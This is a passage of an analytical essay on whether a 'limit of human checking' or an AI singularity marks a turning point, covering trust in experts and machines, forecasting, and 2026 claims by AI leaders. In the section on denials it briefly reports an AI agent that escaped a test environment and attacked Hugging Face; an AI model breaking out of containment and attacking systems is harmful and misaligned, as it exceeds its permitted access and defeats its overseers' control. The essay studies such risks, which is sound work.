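The theorem is that no system can have all three. The proof adapts ideas from Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Suppose an AI system A judges whether programs always stop. The proof constructs a program G, whose input is a program P and a supposed record of A examining P. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P always stops, G runs P on the same input that G received, then outputs something different from P's output. Otherwise G stops at once.

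If A is accurate, G always stops, because it runs P only after A has correctly judged that P stops. Anyone who trusts A can therefore prove that G always stops, but A itself can never reach that verdict. If it did, someone could give G its own code and the record of the verdict. G would then have to output something different from what it outputs on that input, which is impossible.

The people's proof that G always stops assumes that A is accurate. If A is not accurate, G may run forever and the proof fails. A machine could also prove that G always stops if A is accurate, so the result doesn't show that people have an insight machines lack. The result is also about the worst case, and Panigrahy and Sharan accept that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They prove a similar result for systems that give roughly correct probabilities instead of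 certain answers. Developers could train a new version of A to handle G, but the same construction would produce a new problem for that version.

The theorem also doesn't show whether people's trust is justified, because it defines trust as an assumption, regardless of the evidence for it. The checking limit concerns machine results that people can't judge. The theorem gives no reason to think that such results will or won't come, because it concerns a problem that people can solve and a machine can't.

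## Philosophical objections to a decisive threshold

Suppose machines do start to produce important results that no expert can check. That alone would not make the checking limit a decisive turning point. One can reconstruct an argument that it would be one from worries that usually appear separately:

- *Uncheckability:* a time comes when no expert can check important machine results.
- *Helplessness:* people cannot correct what they cannot check, or refuse it on good grounds.
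- *Loss of control:* a society that relies on such results loses control of its course.
- *Permanence:* nobody can undo the loss.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if people rely on the results. A machine could produce uncheckable results for a century without changing anything if no one used them.

### Whether the limit has an edge

Uncheckability can be a decisive threshold only if checking fails at a particular time, and the heap paradox casts doubt on whether there is such a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* reports that philosophers usually credit the paradox to Eubulides, in the fourth century BC. A million grains of sand make a heap, and taking away one grain never turns a heap into something else. But then, after 999,999 removals, the single grain left must still be a heap.

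The same reasoning applies to checking. A mathematician can check a ten-line proof by hand. If she can check a proof of a given length, she can also check one that is a line longer. It seems to follow that she could check all 17 million lines of the first Riemann proof by hand, but she couldn't.

Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, names three popular theories that try to solve the paradox:

- On the *epistemic theory*, there is an exact line, but nobody can know where it is. One particular extra line of proof really would defeat the mathematician.
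- On *supervaluationism*, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every reasonable way of drawing the line. "There is a longest proof she can check" is then true, although no particular length is the longest on every way of drawing it.
- On the *degree theory*, truth comes in degrees. "She can check it" becomes slightly less true with each added line, and the small losses add up.

All three theories allow that a ten-line proof can be checked by hand and a 17-million-line proof cannot, but under none of them could anyone observe the moment when proofs pass the limit. If someone claimed that this happened on a particular day, the claim would be unknowable under the epistemic theory, probably neither true nor false under supervaluationism, and partly true at best under the degree theory.

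The word "expert" is vague as well. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) says an expert must have a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject, not just more than most people have. He concedes that there is "great vagueness" in how much is enough.

A defender can reply that vague boundaries often mark important differences. No particular second turns a child into an adult, but the difference matters a great deal, and lawmakers handle the vagueness by choosing a birthday. This reply is correct that the checking limit can be both vague and important, but a vague limit is still a poor candidate for a single moment that decides the course of history. If checking fades over twenty years, people have twenty years to respond, and the outcome depends largely on what they do. They would also be wise to act well before the limit, because nobody can tell exactly where it is.

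### A limit for whom, and when

The limit of human checking also varies with the person, the result and the date. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) includes this kind of variation in its definition of a related idea, *epistemic opacity*. A process is opaque to someone at a given time if she does not know everything about it that is relevant to whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature prevents her from ever knowing all of that.

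Most computer simulations are essentially opaque to everyone, because they run through too many steps too fast for anyone to follow. Humphreys thought this was new in the 1940s, when scientists first automated the route from theory to application, and that it pushed people away from the centre of science. He called the resulting problem of how people can evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities the *anthropocentric predicament*. Crooked Timber (2026) objects that opacity is much older than computers. For example, people have no access to many of their own brain processes, although they can track the inputs and outputs.

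The objection is fair, because a process can be opaque without exceeding the limit of human checking. Nobody can follow every step of a computer's weather forecast, but anyone can see whether it rained. An opaque process therefore takes experts past the limit only if they have no other way to tell whether the result is right. Training better experts may not always remove the opacity, since Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some of it does not come from people's limitations.

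Whether people can check a statement depends just as much on the date. Goldman's example is the statement that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anyone outdoors there on the day will know.

The uncheckability claim therefore has to be narrowed to the claim that experts cannot tell whether some important results are right *by the time people have to act on them*. This is very plausible, but it was already true of policy advice from human experts.

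### Relying on experts whom one cannot check

It seems doubtful that people are helpless whenever they cannot check a claim themselves, since they already rely on human experts. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) noted that he believed smoking causes lung cancer without having the evidence himself. He had good reasons to believe that *other people* had good reasons to believe it, and he argued that this is enough to make a belief rational. Otherwise, individuals' beliefs would become less rational as their culture learned more, because each person could check a smaller share of what was known.

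Hardwig thought it was sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient who reads a little and then overrules her cardiologist usually ends up with a less justified belief. She can raise objections, but only someone with the cardiologist's training can judge whether they are sound.

Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper by 99 authors on the production of short-lived "charmed" particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team then examined more than two million photographs to find 47 charm events. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the results required it. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the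 community knows it.

People already act on results that no single person can check, but other people can check a human expert. A patient can ask several doctors about a cardiologist, and those doctors can ask others. Hardwig argued that such a chain has to end with someone who has the evidence, because appeals to authority alone cannot establish a truth. In the capacity version of the checking limit, the chain does not end with a human. Relying on machines past the limit therefore differs from the ordinary division of labour. This difference would support the claim that people are helpless past the limit if they had no other grounds for trust or doubt.

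### Judging a source without judging its answer

Goldman objected to Hardwig's description of a layperson's trust in experts as "blind", and listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between experts who disagree. All five become less useful, some more than others, when the experts are machines whose results nobody can check.

| Evidence | With human experts | With machines past the limit |
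|---|---|---|
| Arguments | One expert answers every objection and the other doesn't | Available, but a persuasive machine may win while wrong |
| Agreement | Other experts reach the same view partly independently | Copies of one model add very little |
| Appraisals | Other experts assess them and award qualifications | People can assess the machine only on easier problems |
| Interests and biases | A layperson can find out who paid for a study | The company's interests are visible, but the machine's aims may not be |
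| Track record | Earlier predictions came true | Available where outcomes become plain in time |

Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Agreement from a thousand such followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word. Likewise, if a thousand copies of a model all make the same mistakes, their agreement adds nothing to the answer of one copy.

Interests can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Readers can take a study's sponsor into account without medical training.

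Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence. Someone who knows no astronomy can notice that an astronomer's eclipse predictions keep coming true. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) gives the everyday example of an AI-enabled washing machine that predicts how long a wash will take. Its owner soon learns how far to trust the prediction by comparing it with a clock. Pesce's proposed record of past consultations relies on the same idea and, like other track records, is weaker evidence when outcomes are rare or slow to appear.

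### Trusting a method

Another answer to helplessness is to trust the method that produced a result instead of a person. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend a view they call *computational reliabilism*. Researchers are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce results that are true or otherwise trustworthy. They don't have to follow its steps, so they can know something from a process that is essentially opaque to them. But they do need grounds for calling it reliable, and Durán and Formanek describe four:

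- *Verification and validation:* testing whether the program solves its equations correctly, and whether its results match measurements.
- *Robustness analysis:* finding out whether models with different structures give the same result.
- *History:* the method's past successes and failures.
- *Expert knowledge:* a fairly weak ground by itself, since an expert's opinion can be idiosyncratic.

To illustrate robustness, they describe a comparison of two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that represented individual people and one that represented whole populations and the movement between them. If models this different agree, the result is less likely to be an artefact of either.

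This account works well for a method already tested on similar problems. Past the checking limit, validation becomes difficult because there may be no measurement to compare the result with, and experts' opinions are weaker evidence. People can still rely on verification, robustness and the method's history, but its past successes may all come from easier problems.

A high score can also be a poor guide to reliability. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, using more than 1,850 identity photographs. By a standard measure, the network ranked a random pair, one from each group, correctly about 95% of the time. When they retrained it on random labels, it did no better than guessing, which suggested that it had originally found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán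 argues that this evidence doesn't justify anyone in calling a person a criminal. One reason to agree is that the labels recorded whom the authorities had convicted or were looking for, which is not the same as who had committed a crime. Recognizing this problem required knowledge of the subject, not just the network's score.

The method's reliability may also depend on another method. A simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated, for example, needs random starting positions, so its results are worthless if the random-number generator is faulty. Durán and Formanek require reasons for trusting each method in such a chain, but they say they cannot determine where the chain ends. Hardwig's chain ends with a person who has the evidence, while theirs might end with something simple enough for people to inspect, such as the kernel of a proof checker. Outside mathematics and software, it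 is much less clear what could end the chain.

### Refusing a result without checking it

People can also have good grounds to refuse a result that they can't check. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that they should normally defer to an AI system with a well-established advantage over them, but should withhold or reconsider that deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
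- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

None of these requires checking the answer, so the helplessness claim is false as stated. The rival view, *preemptionism*, holds that a reliable authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons, because mixing in worse judgment lowers accuracy. A calculation shows what this view gets right and what it misses. Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no medical questions correctly 95% of the time, a doctor 80% of the time, and their errors are independent.

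| | Share of cases | How often the machine is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor and machine agree | 77% | 1.3% |
| Doctor and machine disagree | 23% | 17% |

When the doctor and the machine disagree, the machine is usually right, so she would do harm by always overruling it. Her disagreement is still a useful warning. If she postponed treatment whenever they disagreed, she would delay it for 23 of every 100 patients, including four of the five the machine got wrong.

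The doctor's disagreement is no longer a warning if her own judgment is no better than guessing. If she is right half the time, the machine is wrong in 5% of cases whether she agrees or not. Experts are closest to helpless when they can neither check a result nor form an opinion better than chance, and the source has no relevant track record. But this requires much more than being unable to check.

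Lange also thinks people will struggle to notice when they should withhold trust, because AI systems lack the signs of failure that human experts show, such as hesitation and self-doubt. Many models now display their reasoning, but *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that this can encourage people to treat the model as a superior mind and defer to it.

### Whether people can decline to rely on machines

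People lose control only if they base important decisions on results they cannot check, and they can choose not to. De Toffoli and Duede, for example, refuse to accept the Riemann file as a proof, but refusing is easy in this case because nobody's health or income depends on accepting it.

Machines have played chess better than any person for decades, but human tournaments continue because the rules forbid players to consult the machines. In *When machines take over*, Anicker (2025) treats professional chess as a model for medicine and law, where AI may also redistribute authority. The comparison is limited because chess and medicine serve different purposes. Spectators want to watch people play, so they lose nothing from the ban, but a hospital that refused a better diagnosis would harm its patients, who mostly want to get well.

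Competition can increase the disadvantage of refusal. Suppose two investment funds each earn $10 million a year while both follow a rule to use only strategies their analysts can check. If one drops the rule, it earns $15 million and the other earns $4 million. If both drop it, the added risk leaves each with $6 million. Each fund earns more by dropping the rule whatever the other does, so both drop it and earn less than if both had kept it. A regulator could prevent this by enforcing the rule on both, but rival countries have no regulator above them.

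People may rely on machines even when nothing forces them to. *How Go players disempower themselves to AI* (Vazquez Nuñez, 2026) describes a Go school whose students used AI during games. The main reasons were "idle curiosity and laziness", not prizes, according to a passage quoted in *We will happily disempower ourselves* (Collins, 2026). A student would set out to play a normal game, get stuck on a hard move, and glance at the AI program already running on a second screen. This is one school and a low-stakes game, but the example makes it seem less likely that people would always decide deliberately when to hand over control.

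The same school easily stopped almost all of the cheating with camera checks, though a determined cheat could have evaded them. So a modest rule may be enough when the temptation is convenience, but when it is competitive advantage, people will need rules that bind their rivals too.

People can also rely on a source without losing control to it. Passengers who can't fly a plane still choose where to go, and they can tell on landing whether they have arrived. Loss of control becomes a serious danger when people can no longer tell whether a machine is serving the goals they gave it, or when they let it choose the goals.

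### Move 37 and understanding that comes later

People may later come to understand a result they relied on but couldn't check. The best-known example is AlphaGo's move 37, which at first looked like a probable mistake. Dean (2026) recounts in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that Lee Sedol took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game. Lee said the move changed his mind about AlphaGo, which he had thought was merely calculating probabilities.

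AlphaGo's engineers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would have played move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol. The estimate came from a part of the program that had learned to imitate strong players from about 30 million of their moves, so it measures how unusual the move was for a human, not how good it was. AlphaGo's win is some evidence that the move was good, but a player can win despite a weak move.

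Go players have learned a lot from machines since then, but they disagree about how much they understand. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals now train daily with programs such as KataGo and copy their moves. The moves of the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, match the machine's more than 37% of the time. The discussion of Vazquez Nuñez's essay includes a claim that human play has improved only in the first 60 moves, where players can follow memorised sequences. One commenter doubts that memorisation explains this.

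Some evidence from Go is more encouraging. A 2023 paper by Minkyu Shin and colleagues claims in its title that superhuman AI can improve human decisions by increasing novelty. The blogger tuesdaybornwhale discusses it in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* In 2026 Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap, which Lantz describes in *Go Lives* as roughly one extra move at the start. The win doesn't prove that he understands the program's moves, but the best human player is evidently not helpless against it.

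Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the Riemann proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. In both cases, people began to study the machine's work after it had succeeded. The proof is in one respect the better example, because volunteers established within a day that it was correct, whereas nobody could prove that move 37 was the best move on the board.

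In both cases, it was easier to wait for an explanation because the moves and the code stayed available for study and nothing irreversible depended on them in the meantime. A military plan or a newly released organism might do damage before anyone understood why the machine proposed it.

### Whether the loss would be permanent

Societies sometimes recover abilities that they have handed to machines. The United States Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars once satellite navigation was available, but later started again because satellites can fail. It could do so because people and books could still teach the skill. Lange worries that expertise in other fields might waste away until there are no people or books left to teach it.

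Past the checking limit, people who never had the ability to produce or check a result have no old skill to recover and can only do without the result. Suppose a machine designs crops that no biologist can assess, and the crops feed twice as many people. Once the population has grown to match, giving up the crops would cause famine.

But dependence of this kind doesn't require results that nobody can check. Chemists understand how factories turn nitrogen from the air into fertiliser, yet a large share of humanity would go hungry if those factories closed. That reliance became hard to reverse because people adopted the process on such a large scale. The crops in the example would be equally hard to give up if every biologist could assess them. If nobody could, though, people might discover a fatal flaw only after they had come to depend on the crops.

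A serious objection to the claim that the limit of human checking is decisive is that the irreversible step, if there is one, is the decision to depend on something without keeping an alternative. People could take that step years before or after crossing the limit. A society that crossed the limit but kept its alternatives could still change course. The strongest defence is that competition would make the decision nearly automatic once results that people cannot check became available. That may be true of some industries and armies, but it is a claim about institutions that the definition of the limit does not support.

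### Whether anything is beyond human understanding

This leaves open whether some results are permanently beyond human understanding. The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that some probably are. A mind is *cognitively closed* to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. Rats can't grasp some things that monkeys can, and monkeys can't grasp some things that people can, so it would be surprising if people could grasp everything.

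McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. People know consciousness through introspection, which doesn't reveal the brain as a physical object, and they know the brain through the senses, which don't reveal consciousness. He argued that neither introspection nor the senses, nor any inference from them, could supply the concept that links consciousness to the brain. He didn't think the link was supernatural, and a different kind of mind might find it simple.

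The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that can be explained. He draws on the fact that a universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. In his view, a computation underlies any mind's understanding, and people could in principle carry out the same computation, using tools to make up for any lack of speed or memory. He thinks that proposing a barrier that no added speed or memory could remove amounts to claiming that the world is not explicable.

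The central question is whether carrying out a computation is enough for understanding. In John Searle's thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions written in Chinese by following a program one instruction at a time. The answers are good, but the person never understands a word of them. Deutsch could answer that this person has executed the program without creating an explanation, and that people can create new concepts when they need them. McGinn denies that they can always do so. Neither side has a decisive example. Consciousness may be unexplained only because the science is young, and the past success of human explanation is weak evidence about subjects that people might be unable even to formulate.

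If McGinn is right, people will never understand some theories, however long they have. They might still be able to check a machine's results in those areas. The linguist Noam Chomsky gives the example of a rat, which cannot learn a maze whose correct turns follow the prime numbers. The rat can still tell whether a particular turn led to food, and people could likewise test a treatment based on a theory they could not understand. A formal proof would be harder to check, because someone has to understand the statement to know what the machine has proved, and nobody could do that if its definitions used concepts that no person can form. Even a perfect proof checker could then confirm only that the proof was valid, and people still would not know what it proved.

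If Deutsch is right, people can eventually understand any explanation, and an apparent limit on their capacity is only a delay. That rules out the most dramatic picture of the threshold, in which machines' ideas are as far beyond people's understanding as human ideas are beyond a rat's. His view still allows a threshold based on volume, where people could understand each result but wouldn't have time for them all. It also doesn't guarantee that people can check facts for which no evidence survives.

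The two views differ less in practice than they seem to. Humphreys urged philosophers of science to consider what people can do in practice, not only in principle. If a decision is due in a week and understanding the machine's advice would take two hundred years, the people deciding gain little from the fact that their descendants could have understood it. And if the nature of consciousness is the only thing human minds can never understand, humans could still keep control of everything else.

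## Forecasting objections and the dispute over whether it has happened

A forecast can settle an argument about a threshold only if both sides agree beforehand on a measure, the value that counts as crossing the threshold, a date, and a judge. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes one of his own forecasts that had all four. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and estimated that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI runs and scores. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026, so his estimate was indisputably far too low.

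At Davos in January 2026, Elon Musk said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and by the end of 2027 at the latest, according to The Star's *Elon Musk says 'singularity' is here* (2026). He gave dates but did not say what test would settle the forecast or who would judge it, so people who disagree about it now could still disagree in 2028.

### Measures that fall short

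In *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (2019), Lara, Lizcano and colleagues offered what they called the first objective metric of progress toward the singularity, by which they meant AGI that surpasses human intelligence. They listed nine features of intelligence, such as learning, creativity and initiative, and seven achievements of AI, including Deep Blue's chess victory. A feature started with a score of 50% if nothing known ruled it out. They then used Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to raise that score for each relevant achievement. The nine final scores averaged 83%.

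The theorem is sound, but the researchers chose its input probabilities. Averaging the nine features' scores is a bigger problem. Six features ended above 92%, while the other three ended at 50%, 50% and 60%, mostly because there was no evidence about them. If AGI needs all nine features, its probability can't exceed the lowest score, 50%, and if the features were independent, it would be about 14%. The metric also has no date, as Lara and colleagues accept, so no year's outcome could prove it wrong.

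*This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* (2022), from the translation company Translated, measures Time to Edit, the seconds per word that leading professionals need to check and correct a machine's translation. Translated defined the singularity as the point where this falls to one second, which is about how long professionals take per word to check a colleague's translation that needs no changes. The Next Web (2023) reported that Time to Edit had fallen from about 3.5 seconds in 2015 to 2 seconds, and that the company expected it to reach one second in around five years.

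This forecast has a measure, a threshold and a rough date, but Translated, the vendor that judges whether the threshold has been reached, also chose the data. It used only six languages for which machines had plenty of training text. It also left out every sentence that translators didn't edit. Those are the sentences the machine got right, so the average editing time could stay above one second even if almost every translation were perfect.

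Translated's singularity also has little to do with a turning point in history, since a system could translate perfectly and still be unable to design an experiment. It is also the opposite of the limit of human checking, because it comes when experts find a machine's work as easy to check as a colleague's.

A precise date doesn't help if the measure is wrong. In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking post from February 2026, Pedersen fitted hyperbolas, the type of curve behind the 1960 population forecast, to five series of data about AI and got a date in 2034, exact to the millisecond. Only one series, the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI, curved toward infinity. A reader later pointed out that three of the test scores were wrong. Pedersen corrected them, but the date didn't change because the scores had never affected it.

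### Abilities that arrive at different times

A single date makes sense only if the relevant abilities arrive together. AI's abilities are very uneven, so there may be long gaps between the dates when different definitions of AGI are met. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, points out that if AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, those definitions might all have been met at about the same time. She found serious people claiming that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, and others who still thought it was at least a decade away.

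Anil Seth applies the same point to the singularity in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. He says AI is very good at coding and mathematical proofs but less good at common sense and at acting in the physical world, and that the singularity has to be "good at everything and change everything". That standard is demanding, since even a machine that cured every disease would fail it if it couldn't do simple physical tasks.

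Suppose machines overtake the best people at mathematics in 2026, at medicine in 2029 and at plumbing in 2040. Someone who wants a single date for the singularity has to pick the first, the last or something in between, and the choice changes the date by up to 14 years. A threshold in one named field avoids this problem. The self-improvement definition requires machines to be good at AI research, which they could be while still being bad at plumbing.

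### Adoption

The date when machines gain an ability may also be a poor guide to when the world changes. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue this by contrasting AGI with the atomic bomb. The first bomb clearly worked, and it changed world politics almost at once. They don't expect AGI's arrival to be as clear, or its effects as immediate. Companies would still have to build products around it, train staff and reorganise their work, and governments would have to write rules. Electricity, computing and the internet all took decades to spread.

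Suppose machines become able to do a fifth of an economy's work at half the cost. If every firm switched overnight, the economy would save about 10% of its costs. If firms switched evenly over 25 years, it would save an extra 0.4% each year, which is valuable but hard to notice in any one year.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability (what a system can do) from power (what people let it do). In 2018 OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Whether AI outperforms medical researchers, for example, depends partly on whether people allow it to run large experiments on patients, so no laboratory test of the model could settle it. On this view, a company that announces AGI has told businesses and governments nothing they can act on.

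The argument has held up well for the economy as a whole. Todd found no large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026, despite the rapid progress in mathematics and coding. It has held up less well in fields where one person can start using a model without reorganising anything. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, says that researchers at Anthropic, the company he co-founded, now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in its first four years. More code isn't the same as more useful work, and Anthropic is an unusually keen adopter of its own product. Still, "decades" looks too long for software, even if it is about right for hospitals. (In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, also from 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.)

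How long adoption takes depends partly on where AI can learn a job. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan says that AI will often have to learn a job's awkward cases inside real organisations, which limits the speed of adoption. Ajeya Cotra asks what would happen if models became better at transferring skills from fields where data is easy to collect. That would reduce this source of delay, but adoption would still require new rules and reorganised firms.

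The adoption argument is weakest against self-improvement, because AI that does AI research needs to spread only to the handful of companies that built it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI research can accelerate without limit, but they concede that they could be wrong, in which case some of the effects might be abrupt. They think recursive self-improvement could come before or after AGI, and they want early warning systems for it.

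### Recognising the singularity afterwards

Seth argues that people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. Nick Bostrom similarly compares it to crossing a black hole's event horizon without noticing, in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*.

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, also appeals to hindsight. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) quotes his prediction that in ten years people will realise they are now standing "in the foothills of the singularity". This is an odd use of hindsight, because he relies on a judgement that nobody has made yet.

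Some real events are recognised only later. The United States entered a recession in December 2007, and the committee that dates American recessions announced this a year afterwards. There were measures for identifying the recession and a recognised body to judge it, and the delay didn't make it any less real. So late recognition is not evidence that there is no threshold. But a threshold recognised only afterwards can't give people the warning they would want before an irreversible change.

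### Why people set thresholds anyway

A threshold can be useful even if nothing special happens at that point. A town might agree to evacuate when its river reaches five metres, although 4.9 metres is nearly as dangerous. The rule works because residents accept it before the flood, when nobody has a reason to bargain over it. Such a rule needs a measure, a threshold and someone to judge whether it has been crossed, but it doesn't need a predicted date, so it avoids the hardest part of forecasting.

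Toner advises people to stop talking about AGI and instead name the specific milestone that would change things and explain why. Her examples include AI that fully automates AI research, which could start an intelligence explosion, and AI that no longer needs people for energy or chips and could therefore do without them. Governments could plan for either milestone, but they can do little with a claim that AGI has arrived.

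Even with a good measure, it is difficult to place the line. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's measure of task length to predict when an *automated coder* would arrive, meaning AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that it is unclear what task length corresponds to such a coder, or whether any finite length does.

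Agreeing on a line in advance also makes it harder to deny later that anything has happened. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) accuses sceptics of a "neverending shell game". He says that twenty years ago even cautious computer scientists would have said that the time to panic was when AI agents escaped containment to hack websites, or when AI solved major mathematical problems. Both had happened by September 2026, and he complains that many sceptics then drew a new line.

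Aaronson thinks the news of 2026 would clearly have looked like the beginning of a singularity to people twenty years earlier. In his view, the singularity has started but is "wildly unevenly distributed", since he still unloads his own dishwasher but expects never to be needed to prove a theorem again.

His complaint is fair against anyone who quietly drops a line they once accepted, but there can be good reasons to move one. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue showed that chess was a poor measure of general intelligence, so sticking to that line would have been a mistake. Aaronson's test has the same weakness, because people in 2006 knew less than they do now about which abilities go together. A sceptic who moves a line should say what was wrong with the old one and what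 they will conclude if AI crosses the new one.

### The declarations of 2026

Musk made the first of the year's declarations. LaPresse (2026) reported on 7 January that he said people had "entered the technological singularity", which he described as an irreversible moment when AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence. At Davos later that month, he forecast machines smarter than any human within two years. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless "entered" means the process has begun. That may be what he meant, because at the end of January, according to Fortune (2026), he wrote of "the very early stages of the singularity" after seeing a social network for AI agents.

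Hassabis closed Google's developer conference in May with his "foothills" line. He told Semafor that to him the singularity "means the era that we're in". By that definition, people would already be in the singularity, not at its foothills. He gave a clearer forecast for AGI, which he thought could arrive in four years or sooner, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

A year before he declared that people were in the singularity, Sam Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. He also wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit", along one smooth curve, and that wonders become routine and then people expect them. He called AI's help with AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", but didn't claim that AI was rewriting itself.

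A smooth path can cross a point of no return, as in Bostrom's comparison, so Altman's two claims are compatible. But Altman doesn't identify anything that people could have undone before 2025 and can't undo now. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi objects to the reassuring tone of Altman's essay because he thinks the default outcome is very clearly not fine. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) warns that if the change comes gradually while daily life seems normal, people could treat each new ability as another sign that the singularity has arrived.

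Clark gave the clearest definition of the four. In a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October, he described the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people find it hard to keep up. He said there was now convincing evidence that it had begun. He repeated the claim in a later issue of his newsletter, after an AI system proved a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008. The system completed the proof on the third day of its run, and the proof checker Lean verified it.

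All four men lead or co-founded companies that develop AI. That is a reason to examine their claims closely, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Clark told his readers that he is both a narrator of AI progress and a participant in it.

### The denials

The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, went through several definitions and rejected each:

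- *Growth beyond human control:* people can still switch AI off, and a person at OpenAI launched the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.
- *Merging with machines:* people have not become much smarter through brain implants, as Kurzweil expects.
- *The failure of prediction:* he doesn't think people have lost the ability to see ahead.
- *Good's ultraintelligent machine:* of ten demanding tasks that he had set out in a bet, AI could do no more than two by his count.

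Marcus also complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the term. That is a little unfair to Musk and Hassabis, who had defined it loosely. Clark's definition came later. Marcus's point about switching AI off is accurate, but it doesn't account for the competition that makes companies unwilling to do it. He mentions that competition himself and blames it on greed.

Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that the Hugging Face attack showed incompetent security, not superintelligence. He said that properly isolated test systems are routine and that he had helped design one for Britain's National Health Service. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the escape as proof of a singularity, but it doesn't address the mathematics.

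Crowcroft also accepted that AI is slowly becoming the main source of improvements in AI, but thought this was nothing new because people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age. The comparison misses Good's point, because stone tools did not design other tools. The question is how much of the design work people still have to do.

### The same facts under different definitions

Much of this dispute is about the word. The table applies each definition to the facts of early December 2026.

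| Definition | The facts | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| A quantity becomes infinite | Every measured quantity is finite | No |
| Economic growth accelerates sharply | AI companies' revenue has soared, but GDP shows no large effect | No |
| Machines beat people at every intellectual task | They lead in some fields, including much of mathematics, and lag in others | No |
| AI improves itself with little human help | AI speeds up AI research, but people still choose goals and validate results | No, but it is getting closer |
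| Prediction fails | Forecasters misjudged the pace, especially in mathematics, but got other things right | Not in general |
| Experts can't check results, however long they have | People with proof checkers have kept up in mathematics | Not in mathematics |
| Results arrive faster than experts can check them | Biology has far more predicted protein structures than laboratories can test | Arguably, in some fields |

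Clark's definition does better than most of these. Mathematicians struggled to keep up in the autumn of 2026, so by his standard the singularity had begun in at least one field. But the standard is low, because experts in AI struggled to keep up even when people wrote nearly all the papers. To justify calling this a singularity, Clark would have to show that the new pace changes something the old one didn't. His best candidate is a faster rate of invention across the whole economy, which he predicts but can't yet show.

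Marcus is right by Good's definition, and Altman could be right if the singularity is a gradual process that ends in superintelligence. Both can accept every fact in the table. In 2025 Altman wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that could work out novel insights, and it did. That successful forecast is evidence against the singularity having happened under the prediction definition.

### How well forecasters have done

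Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders, the main exception, were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

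| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
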